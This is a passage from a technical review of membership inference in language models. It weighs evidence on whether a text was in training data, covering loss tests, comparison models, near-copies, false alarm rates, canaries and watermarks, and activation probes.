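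The study used 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six famous novels. The number of copies often differed between the datasets. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's data and about 10 times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times and 14 times. For each sentence, Nik Khah calculated two differences:

loss difference = loss in OLMo 2 − loss in Pythia

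count difference = log(copies in OLMo 2's data + 1) − log(copies in Pythia's data + 1)

If exposure makes a sentence easier to predict, the loss difference should fall as the count difference rises. One model might predict a particular author's sentences better for reasons unrelated to exposure, so Nik Khah compared each sentence only with others from the same novel.

The rank correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for models with about 13 billion. Both have the expected sign, but exposure accounts for less than 1% of the variation. When Nik Khah shuffled the loss differences within each novel, 1.6% of the shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the one for the 7-billion models, and 6.7% gave one as strong as that for the 13-billion models.

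An ordinary loss test on OLMo 2 1B shows where a document's trace can be detected. Most of the non-members were sentences from the same books with one word changed.

| Sentences | Copies in the training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of novels | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| Middle of novels | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| Middle of novels | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | About 1,200 (median) | 0.83 |

Detection doesn't improve as the number of copies rises from 1 to 999. The test does much better on famous lines, but these are common in both datasets, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. The result for famous lines also comes from only 12 originals and 10 altered versions.

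Even the scores for ordinary sentences may not come from memory. OLMo 2 assigned the original a higher probability than its altered version in more than 90% of pairs. The gap was about 0.4 nats (units of log probability) per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. It was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so the original word seems to be more probable because it fits better, not because the model has seen the sentence. A test that compared each original with its altered version would score above 0.9 and could be mistaken for an excellent membership detector.

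Larger models may remember more. For the twelve famous lines, the gap grew from 0.55 nats in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.93 nats in the 13-billion-parameter model. The lines were equally famous for both, so memory explains the growth better than fame does, but twelve lines are too few to settle the question.

### Adding real documents to OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues reran the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, in which the model trains on 50 billion tokens after an earlier stage of 4 trillion. To control exposure, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The chosen documents replaced about 0.1% of the original tokens.

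The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, had already published a model trained on the original data in the same order. This model served as a twin that had not seen the new documents. For each document, the team calculated

gain = average log probability per token in the new model − the same average in the twin

effect of training = gain of the added document − gain of its partner

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the added document appeared once and neither document had a long verbatim overlap with the earlier training data. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, so each token became about 2% more probable. The added document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. A single exposure therefore has a clear effect on average, but the effect varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average effect.

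An attacker has to judge whether a document was in the training data without knowing how much training raised the probability the model gives it. The results depend on which other model the attacker can use for comparison.

| Comparison model | AUROC | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary loss test | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| None, best of seven tests | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| OLMo 2 before this stage of training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
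| Model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |

The tests without a comparison model do little better than guessing, even though training did change the model. A score near 0.5 on a fair benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept no trace of a document. But even with an exact twin as the comparison model, which no real attacker would have, the test finds fewer than 4 in 100 members at a strict cutoff.

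Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the share of members found with the exact twin from 3.8% to 8.8%. Also using a separate cutoff for each source raised it to 31.4%, but these cutoffs require non-members from the same source and depend on a few high-scoring ones. With separate cutoffs but no noise adjustment, the test found 52% of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 5.5% of scientific papers.

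The experiment covers one small model and one stage of its training. The attacks used only token probabilities, so the results don't show whether activations would reveal more.

### Related documents and whole collections

The new model also became better at predicting documents it had never seen. Scientific papers that the coin flip kept out of the training data gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that papers gained on average from being included. Most of the added text was scientific papers, so the model probably improved on papers in general. An investigator who sees that a paper has become easier to predict could easily mistake this improvement for a memory of the paper.

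Testing many documents together averages out much of the variation between them. With the exact twin as the comparison model, comparing the average score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members gave an AUROC of 0.990. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, compared with 87 pairs when the comparison model came from before this stage of training.

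Averaging over a larger collection makes a fair comparison more reliable, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the groups, and it makes errors caused by that difference look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

### Repetition, forgetting and later training

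Banaei's team also added some scientific papers more than once. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies of each paper | Average effect, nats per token | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because each comes from about 100 pairs. Still, the team could detect most of the papers after eight copies, whereas hundreds of copies made little difference for the sentences from novels. Other differences between the experiments could explain this difference. The papers are thousands of tokens long instead of a dozen words, they appeared near the end of the model's training, and the team had an almost identical model for comparison.

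No fixed number of copies makes a text detectable. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times. With the same number of copies, models memorized the inserted text better when trained on 100 billion tokens than on 500 billion.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) studied repetition in a model trained on 210 billion tokens. Including benchmark questions and their answers four times in the training data raised the model's score on them by about one percentage point, while including them 144 times raised it by 19. Standard loss tests found no signal for ordinary text that appeared once.

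Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget a text that doesn't reappear. Banaei's team tracked this forgetting by saving the model every 1,000 updates. For documents added early in the stage, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of it remained at the end. For documents added late, it peaked at 0.0217, but 82% remained. Both sets of documents ended with an effect of about 0.018 nats per token.

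The two results match because the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, fell steadily to zero during this stage. Early documents made a larger change, but more training followed to overwrite that change. Someone who examined only the final model might conclude that it had forgotten nothing. With a different learning rate schedule, early and late documents might not be equally detectable.

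When Banaei and colleagues turned the new model and its twin into chat assistants using the same post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The effect was also no longer strongest for the same documents, with a correlation of only 0.32 between a pair's effect before and after post-training.

### When is a text part of the training data?

These experiments label each document as a member or a non-member of the training data, but in practice a text may appear there as a reprint, an excerpt or a paraphrase. Even a change of file format reduced the effect. When Banaei's team trained a model on the LaTeX source of scientific papers and tested it on text taken from the PDFs, the effect was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%).

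Altered copies can also add up, and several of them can leave a stronger trace than one exact copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with sequences planted in a model's training data. A membership test had an AUROC of 0.90 when the data contained ten exact copies of a sequence, and 0.87 when most of the copies had four tokens replaced. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy.

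Near-copies also help explain why a model that Liu and colleagues retrained without certain passages still completed about 40% of them when only exact copies had been deleted, which was their mildest rule. The share fell to about 1% under their strictest rule, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage.

The surviving passages included famous quotations under the mildest rule, but more of them were predictable patterns under the strictest rule. The team found no case where a model seemed to have written an original passage that happened to match.

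No single rule for overlap works well in every case. A rule that requires a long match misses lightly edited reprints, while one that accepts a short match counts common phrases as evidence of copying. A developer could also exploit the rule. Liu's team took a social media post that the models were extremely unlikely to have seen and created up to 2,000 versions of it, replacing about half of the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original post word for word, although a search of the fine-tuning data for long shared passages would find nothing.

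Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment on verbatim completion in their own training run. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none had appeared in its training data in exactly that form. A verbatim completion is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on some version of the text's wording, unless the wording is easy to predict. It is weaker evidence that a particular copy was in the training data.

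Near-copies cause a similar problem for membership tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned many copies of Pythia 2.8B on news articles. They varied separately whether the data included a particular article and whether it included near-copies of that article, such as versions from other outlets.

| What the test has to detect | AUROC |
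|---|---|
| The article, when there are no near-copies | 0.87 |
| Near-copies, when the article is absent | 0.98 |
| The article, when near-copies are also present | 0.75 |

The team then set a cutoff for each article that should give 1% false alarms, using models that had seen neither the article nor its near-copies. When models had seen only near-copies, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of the absent articles. The overall false alarm rate therefore depends on the share s of absent articles that have near-copies in the training data:

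overall rate = (1 − s) · rate without near-copies + s · rate with near-copies

If only 10% of absent articles have near-copies in the data, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. Paraphrases with almost no shared wording raised the false-alarm rate much less. With a cutoff meant to give 5% false alarms, the test flagged 10% of absent articles whose paraphrases were in the data.

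Fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than a single exposure during pretraining, so near-copies may not mislead tests this badly on ordinary pretraining data, but they can still mislead them. If testers cannot rule out near-copies, the team recommends giving no verdict on the exact text and reporting only that the model saw it or something close to it. That could be enough to show that a news story reached a model, but not that the developer copied it from a particular newspaper.

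### Can anyone know the false alarm rate?

A membership test is convincing only if it would rarely flag a text that the model had not been trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider cannot soundly estimate how often this would happen. They define the rate for a particular text:

false alarm rate = chance that the test flags this text in a model trained without it

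The direct way to measure how often a test wrongly flags a text is to train the same model many times without the text and count how often the test flags it. Outsiders rarely have the training data or the exact procedure, and training a large commercial model even once more would cost too much. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each.

The most common substitute is a set of texts published after the model's training ended. These texts differ from older ones in date and subject. They also show how often one model flags various texts, when the rate needed is how often models trained without a particular text flag it. Suppose that models trained without a certain article still give it a low loss in half of all training runs, but always give the comparison articles a high loss. A test that flags low losses then has a 50% false alarm rate for this article,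 but the rate estimated from the comparison articles is zero.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of training reduces the difference in dates, but the test then covers only that short period. The developer may have collected a source much earlier, in which case neither group of texts from that source was in the training data. The official end date may also be inaccurate.

A third approach compares a published text with versions that the author never published. But publication affects what other people write. To show this, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. Even if a model's training data left out the books, it would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. The model would therefore assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same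 text with Leo Osborne's name, and the test would wrongly indicate that the books were in its training data.

This problem also affects some evidence in lawsuits. A group of authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could learn to do this from web pages about the books, without being trained on the books themselves.

Their argument is strongest for commercial models with secret training data. With an open model, outsiders can train a comparison model, and in Banaei's experiment a model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as useful as the exact twin. But one comparison model is a small sample of the models that training without the text could have produced, and near-copies remain a problem. A score with an unknown error rate can't replace a developer's training records, but it may still be a good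 reason to ask for them.

### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence, because none of them requires retraining the model. The first is a random string, called a canary, which a publisher hides in a text before releasing it. The publisher picks the string at random from N possibilities and later ranks all N by how well the model predicts them. If the model was not trained on the chosen string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top:

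chance that the chosen string ranks among the top k ≤ k / N

If a publisher picks a canary string at random from 1,000 possibilities, the chance that it ranks in the top 10 for a model that wasn't trained on it is at most 1%. This holds for any such model because the randomness comes from the publisher's choice, not the training process. The string also has to be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Canaries can't help with texts already public, and a developer may remove them when cleaning the data.

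The second kind is a watermark. A publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on such text may pick up the same preference, and the publisher can calculate how likely that preference is to arise by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected watermarks when as little as 5% of the training text contained them. Five percent is a small share of a fine-tuning dataset, but far more than one publisher is likely to contribute to a large pretraining dataset.

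Bordt and Pawelczyk detected a different watermark after a single exposure, at a false alarm rate of 1%. They made the watermark by adding random noise to the token vectors during training, so a developer can use it to audit its own model, but a publisher cannot add it by changing a text.

The third kind of evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false alarm rate as roughly

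number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

Continuing "1 2 3 4" correctly doesn't show that a model was trained on a particular text, because there is one obvious continuation. The opening of a news report has so many possible continuations that an exact match of several sentences is very unlikely to be chance. This estimate assumes that a model trained without the report would assign all of these continuations about equal probability, which is false if its training data contains near-copies.

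### From a flag to a probability

Even when a test's error rates are known, they don't show how likely it is that a flagged text was in the training data. That also depends on how likely it was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after a flag = odds before · (share of members flagged / share of non-members flagged)

Suppose a test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, which is close to the results for OLMo 2. A flag then multiplies the odds by five. If half of the texts under suspicion were in the training data, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If only 1% were, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Counting 10,000 texts gives the same answers:

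| Members among 10,000 texts | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged texts that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

In the second case, a positive result makes membership about five times as likely as before, but 95 in 100 accusations would still be false. A negative result barely lowers the probability of membership, for example from 50% to 49%, because the test misses 95% of members.

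The result also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the test flags 5% of non-members instead of 1%, a flag leaves the odds of membership unchanged. In the news experiment, near-copies had this effect on a much stronger test. A flag multiplied the odds by about 62 without near-copies and by about 1 with them. Starting from even odds, a flag would raise the probability of membership to about 98% in the first case and leave it at about 50% in the second.

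*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of false identifications among the texts a method names, instead of the average false alarm rate. That share is closer to what matters in a dispute, but limiting it can leave very few texts to name. Banaei and colleagues tried a similar limit of 5% on a set in which half of the documents were members. Even with the exact twin, the basic test named none of the 4,832 members, and the version that adjusts for noise named about 54.

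The same calculation shows that a familiarity signal for a novelist is weak evidence that a model was trained on one particular chapter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe classifies the novelist's name as familiar in 99% of models trained on the chapter and in 95% of models trained without it, because interviews, reviews and library catalogues also mention the name. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a model was trained on the chapter by only 1.04, which raises a probability of 50% to 51%.

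A probe that reads only the name also gives the same score for every chapter the novelist has written, so it can't show which chapters the model was trained on. A test for a particular chapter has to use that chapter's wording and give lower scores to chapters that appeared in the training data only through quotations and summaries.

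## Is membership information present inside a model but missing from its output?

A loss test will miss a text if the activations hold a trace of it that doesn't affect the model's predictions. To test whether this happens, Dai and colleagues measured how much information about a text the activations encode at every layer, and how much of that information the model's readout can express. They then compared how training changed the two measures for members and non-members.

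### Encoded and expressed information

A membership probe produces one guess per text, so a small set of texts gives it little to learn from. Dai's team worked with individual tokens instead. They gave a model a mathematics problem together with its reference solution, recorded the residual stream just before each token of the solution, and calculated three losses for that token:

- The null loss comes from a guess that ignores the activations and uses only how often each token appears in other solutions.
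- The probe loss comes from a linear probe trained to predict the next token from one layer's activations and tested on problems it was not trained on.
- The readout loss comes from applying the model's own readout to that layer's activations, as if it were the last layer.

Subtracting these losses gives the scores:

encoded score D = null loss − probe loss

expressed score U = null loss − readout loss

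gap G = D − U = readout loss − probe loss

Suppose the null loss is 8 nats, the probe loss is 5 and the readout loss is 7. Then D is 3, U is 1 and G is 2. Each one-nat drop in loss multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7, so the probe makes that token about 20 times as probable as the null guess does, while the readout makes it only about 2.7 times as probable. The layer therefore contains information about the next token that the readout cannot yet use.

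A gap like this between D and U is normal. Before any extra training, D was already positive in the early layers, then rose and levelled off. U started below zero, which is worse than the null guess, and caught up in later layers as the model converted its activations into a form the readout can use. The gap can turn negative at the last layer, because the readout is designed for that layer and the probe was trained on only a few solutions. D is therefore a lower bound on what the activations contain, and changes in the scores are more informative than their absolute size.

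### Separating membership from training in general

Training on mathematics can change the scores for all mathematics problems, including those left out of the training data. To isolate the effect of membership, Dai and colleagues used a difference-in-differences calculation:

member effect = average change in score for members − average change in score for non-members

Suppose training lowers U from 1.0 to 0.5 for members and from 1.0 to 0.3 for non-members. The member effect is −0.5 − (−0.7) = +0.2, even though the readout got worse for both groups.

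This calculation removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one set of problems being easier to predict, but not a difference in how the groups respond to training. If training stored membership information that the output did not show, the member effect would be clearly positive for D and near zero for U.

### Fine-tuning and reconstruction training

The main experiments used Tülu 2 7B, an open model, and two sets of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict fixed reference solutions. The member effect was positive for both D and U and grew with more passes through the training data.

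The team also tested reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used the method from *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for reconstructing the rest of a text from its beginning. They started with a model fine-tuned on the members for one pass, then applied reinforcement learning to both members and non-members. If reinforcement learning brought out a trace of the earlier fine-tuning, the results should differ between the two groups.

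Across all these training methods, D changed by only −0.10 to +0.05 nats, so the activations still encoded the solutions about as well as before. Reinforcement learning lowered U by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers, which means the readout expressed the solutions much less. This is good evidence that a model can keep encoding information while expressing it less, although this happened for both members and non-members.

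U fell less for members. With the stronger version of the reconstruction method, the member effect on U at the last layer was +0.18 nats on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and +0.20 on the Olympia Math set. An effect of 0.2 nats makes each token of a member's solution about 22% more probable than if its score had changed as much as a non-member's. D showed no comparable member effect. The results were similar when the team measured changes from the fine-tuned model instead of the original one, so the effect on U came mainly from the reinforcement learning.

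The difference between members and non-members grew in the readout but not in what the probe could recover, which is the opposite of what we would expect if membership information were present inside the model but missing from its output. The scores could still miss a trace of membership that doesn't help predict the next token.

The reward may also have created part of the difference. The stronger version uses a refined form of Min-K% to estimate whether each text is a member, and rewards reconstruction of the true text more often when the estimate is high. It therefore treats members differently whenever the estimate is better than guessing. The estimate has an AUROC of 0.783 on AIME, 0.602 on Olympia Math and 0.506 on a set of Wikipedia articles. If the reward caused the member effect, the effect should be weaker on the Wikipedia articles, and it was. But at the last layer the effect was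 slightly larger on Olympia Math than on AIME, which doesn't fit this explanation.

The samples were small, with 16 members and 16 non-members per run for AIME and 32 of each for Olympia Math. In Yin's AIME set, the members come from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so the groups might respond differently to training for reasons other than membership. Olympia Math has a random split, which makes its result more convincing.

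### Rewards for correct final answers

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, a test question can end up among the practice problems and so become a member of the training data. To imitate this, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B on 640 mathematics problems, 64 of which were the members they wanted to detect, and held out another 64 as non-members. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.05 for putting an answer in the requested format. The reward did not depend on the reference solution.

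The training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all 32 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The team therefore chose member and non-member problems that the model solved on some attempts but not all.

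For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the members' reference solutions. The table gives AUROC for two tests that use the probability of the reference solution.

| Training | Loss test | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

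The tests detected fine-tuning well but did no better than guessing after reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning had worked. Accuracy on the practice problems rose from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second, and 59 of the 64 members contributed to at least one update. The loss on reference solutions rose by 0.56 nats for members and by almost the same amount for non-members.

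The activations gave little sign of membership either. In the deep layers, the member effects were:

| Training | Effect on D | Effect on U |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.042 | +0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | +0.002 | +0.028 |

Over training, the model's success rate per attempt rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, and more than half of that increase came from the drop on non-members. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so its size is very uncertain.

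Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, explain why loss tests are poorly suited to this kind of training. Fine-tuning makes one fixed text more probable, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more probable, and those answers may not resemble the reference solution.

One test compares a model with its version from before reinforcement learning, measuring how much more often the model solves a problem and how much its way of answering has changed. The AUROC for identifying training problems was about 0.8 when the testers had labeled examples from the same source as those problems. The test worked less well on problems that the earlier model already solved consistently, because training had little left to change.

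Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found a sign of membership without using an earlier version of the model. They sampled 32 answers to each problem and measured how many edits would turn one answer into another. Answers to problems from the training data were more alike. A score based on the closest matches had an average AUROC of 0.70 across eight models, compared with 0.60 for a loss test. For four of those models, members and non-members came from different sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart. On the other four, which the team trained in a controlled setting, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

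Membership information can therefore be missing from the probability a model assigns to a reference solution but present in the answers it writes, so a probe that beats a loss test may have found information that is also in the output.

### Traces that need a comparison model

The strong results after fine-tuning also depend on the size of the training set. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put an open 7-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning and two further stages of training, using over 2.5 million examples in total. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collections. The best of twelve detection methods had an average AUROC of only 0.529. All twelve used the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether methods using hidden states would have done better.

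They also fine-tuned the model on smaller sets and applied Min-K%, with and without subtracting the score from a comparison model:

| Fine-tuning examples | Min-K% alone | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

With 100,000 examples, as in Banaei's experiment, the trace was still in the output but showed clearly only against a comparison model. Qwen2.5 7B, a model from another developer, worked just as well for the comparison. The tests were not effective on the full-sized training run, even with a comparison model.

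### Can steering bring out membership?

If membership corresponded to a single direction in the activations, steering along it might make the output reveal membership without further training. To test this on the fine-tuned model, Dai and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for non-members from the average for members at layer 24. The direction was stable across resampled texts, with an average cosine of 0.96 between estimates.

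Adding the direction at layer 24 gave a membership AUROC of 0.56, not a statistically significant gain. Adding it at layers 24 to 27 raised the AUROC to 0.60, and reversing the direction returned it to chance. The later layers removed most of the change made at layer 24 before it could affect the output. Only about 5% of the added vector remained at the final layer, compared with 75% for random directions.

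After the reconstruction training, the team could not find a stable direction. The average cosine similarity between estimates was only 0.44 to 0.54. Between 78% and 95% of the variation in how reinforcement learning changed the activations lay along one direction, but members and non-members shared most of that shift, so there was no reliable member direction to amplify.

### Where the member effect forms

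To find out which layers produced the member effect after reconstruction training, the team ran the original and trained models on the same text and swapped their activations at one layer. They calculated two shares:

forward share = member effect in the original model with the trained model's activations / full member effect

reverse share = member effect in the trained model with the original model's activations / full member effect

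If the effect is already present at that layer, the forward share should be near 1 and the reverse share near 0. If later layers produce it, the values should be the other way round. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the forward share minus the reverse share.

| Layer | AIME | Olympia Math |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.41 to −0.48 | −1.20 to −0.63 |
| 20 | −3.04 to +0.59 | +0.31 to +0.93 |

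On Olympia Math, the effect forms between layers 8 and 20. On AIME, it forms after layer 8, but the second interval is too wide to show where. This is because both shares are divided by the full member effect, which was close to zero in this test. The +0.18 nats measured on AIME may therefore be less reliable than it looks, since the team calculated it using only the tokens that occur in the solutions, while the swapping test used the whole vocabulary.

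In the Olympia Math result, the member effect was already present by layer 20, although the readout comes after the last layer. The change in readout therefore probably means that training changed the middle layers so that they put existing information into a form the readout could use. A linear probe can recover information from many directions, so D could stay about the same while U changed.

D showed almost no member effect below the layers where the effect formed. The one exception was layer 8 on AIME, where the effect was +0.022 nats (confidence interval 0.007 to 0.036). This is the closest the experiment comes to finding membership information in the activations before it appears in the output, but the effect is small and did not appear on Olympia Math.

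### A contamination detector that compares layers

A different use of activations gave higher scores. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked for questions that a model had practised during reinforcement learning by observing how its activations respond when the wording changes. For each question, another language model writes similar ones with different numbers. The method then replaces a key fact, such as a length in a geometry problem, with a blank and writes several paraphrases of the result. It takes three measurements at every layer:

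- how far the activations move when the fact disappears, compared with the similar questions
- whether they move in the same direction as for the similar questions
- how much they vary between paraphrases

The first measurement, for example, is

shift score = (shift for this question − average shift for similar questions) / standard deviation of the shifts for similar questions

If a model has memorized a question, removing a fact from the question should disturb the model's activations more than usual, and paraphrasing it should disturb them less. LaRA compares its three measurements with those for questions known to be absent from the training data, then averages the results over the layers. It doesn't train a probe on questions labeled as part of the training data.

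Gwak's team tested three public models, using 30 problems from each model's training data as members and 30 from AIME 2026 as non-members. They compared LaRA with six tests that use the output. One of these, from *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), prompts a model for a second, different solution and checks whether the model's uncertainty follows the same pattern in both.

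| Model | LaRA | Best output test | LaRA combined with second-solution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3.1 7B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LaRA does clearly better than the output tests on only one model, and the comparison favours any method that detects easy problems. One member asks by what percentage $8.50 exceeds $5.50, which is far easier than an AIME problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model Eurus was built from already solved 8 of Eurus's 30 members but only 1 of the 30 non-members. The samples are also small, and on Eurus after further training, the 95% confidence interval for the second-solution test ran from 0.52 to 0.83.

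A second experiment provides better evidence. Gwak and colleagues trained Eurus and LIMR further on logic puzzles, then compared the puzzles in the training data with others from the same source. The ranges cover two kinds of puzzle and two stages of training.

| Model | LaRA | Second-solution test |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| LIMR | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.53 |

For LIMR, the activations separate members from non-members well, while the output test is close to guessing. This is the strongest sign here of membership information present inside a model but missing from its output. But the experiment compared LaRA with only one output test. It did not count how often the model solved each puzzle or measure how similar its answers were, both of which revealed membership in other models. It also had no blind baseline.

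In LaRA, closer agreement with the shifts for similar questions and less variation between paraphrases count as signs of membership. But in the team's layer-by-layer analysis of LIMR on the first set of problems, members on average showed less agreement and more variation than non-members. It is therefore hard to see how the combined score could reach 0.80 for the reason the team proposes.

LaRA's results don't necessarily conflict with the near-zero member effects in Qwen2 7B. Dai's scores measure how much the activations reveal about a reference solution, while LaRA measures how they respond to changes in the question. Reinforcement learning could alter that response without altering what the activations reveal about the solution. Running LaRA on Dai's model, with its 64 members and 64 non-members, would test this directly. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) also gives reason for caution.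 It probed residual streams with strict controls for differences between the texts and found no sign of membership, even in models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, although noise in the correction could have hidden a weak signal.

### Predicting a text and claiming to recognize it

None of these experiments asked a model whether it had seen a problem before. U measures whether the readout favours the next token of a solution, not whether it favours "Yes" when a user asks if the model has seen that solution. The separation of D and U therefore shows that a model can encode more than it expresses, but not that it encodes membership information missing from its answers about membership.

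A study of factual knowledge comes closer to testing both kinds of output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three chat models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as

knowledge = share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher

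Two of the scores used the probability that the model would write the answer. For another, the team showed the model the answer and measured the probability that the model would call it true, which is close to a verbal claim. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations. The team counted knowledge as hidden only if the internal score did better than every score based on the output.

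It did so in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The difference was 57% for a Gemma model but only 14% for a Llama model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

The same standard would suit membership. The test would compare pairs of texts instead of pairs of answers, with one text from the training data and the other from a random held-out set. The output scores would include the loss, a comparison with another model, and the margin between "Yes" and "No". By this standard, Dai's attempt to classify whole texts after fine-tuning showed no hidden membership information, because the ordinary loss test did better than the probe. The result for LIMR is more promising, but LaRA would also have to beat the other output scores, including the model's yes-or-no answer.

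## Can a model be trained to say what its hidden states show?

A model may fail to report a familiarity signal because its training never connected that signal to what it says. Further training could add the connection. Researchers have trained models to label texts as members or non-members of the training data, to reconstruct texts they may have seen, and to state the limits of what they can do. Others have used a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. High scores in these experiments can mislead, because training reinforces whatever leads to the right answer, even if it isn't a trace of the model's earlier training.

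### Teaching a model to answer yes or no

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-Tuner*, asked chat models whether a text was in their training data and trained them to answer correctly. They did this with a soft prompt, a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input like extra words. The score for a text was

score = probability of "Yes" / probability of "No"

and a score of at least 1 counted as a claim of membership. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so for these the team trained the soft prompt to widen the difference in loss between members and non-members, then applied the usual loss test.

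The training used only 80 members and 80 non-members. Most tests used WIKIMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA whose non-members describe events from March 2024 onward. The table gives average AUROC.

| Models and test set | Best existing test | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, WIKIMIA-24 | 0.633 | 0.971 |
| Base models, WIKIMIA-24 | 0.775 | 0.980 |
| Chat models, WikiMIA | 0.654 | 0.894 |
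| Base models, WikiMIA | 0.769 | 0.899 |

The AUROC for Llama 2 was still above 0.95 with only 30 texts of each kind. Fu and colleagues believe that the soft prompt reactivates memories that had faded during chat training. But a chat model can already tell an event in 2024 from one in 2014, and 60 examples are plenty to teach it to answer "No" for recent events. Scores also rose with model size and text length. The team attributes this to memory, but larger models are also better at dating a text, and longer texts contain more clues to their date.

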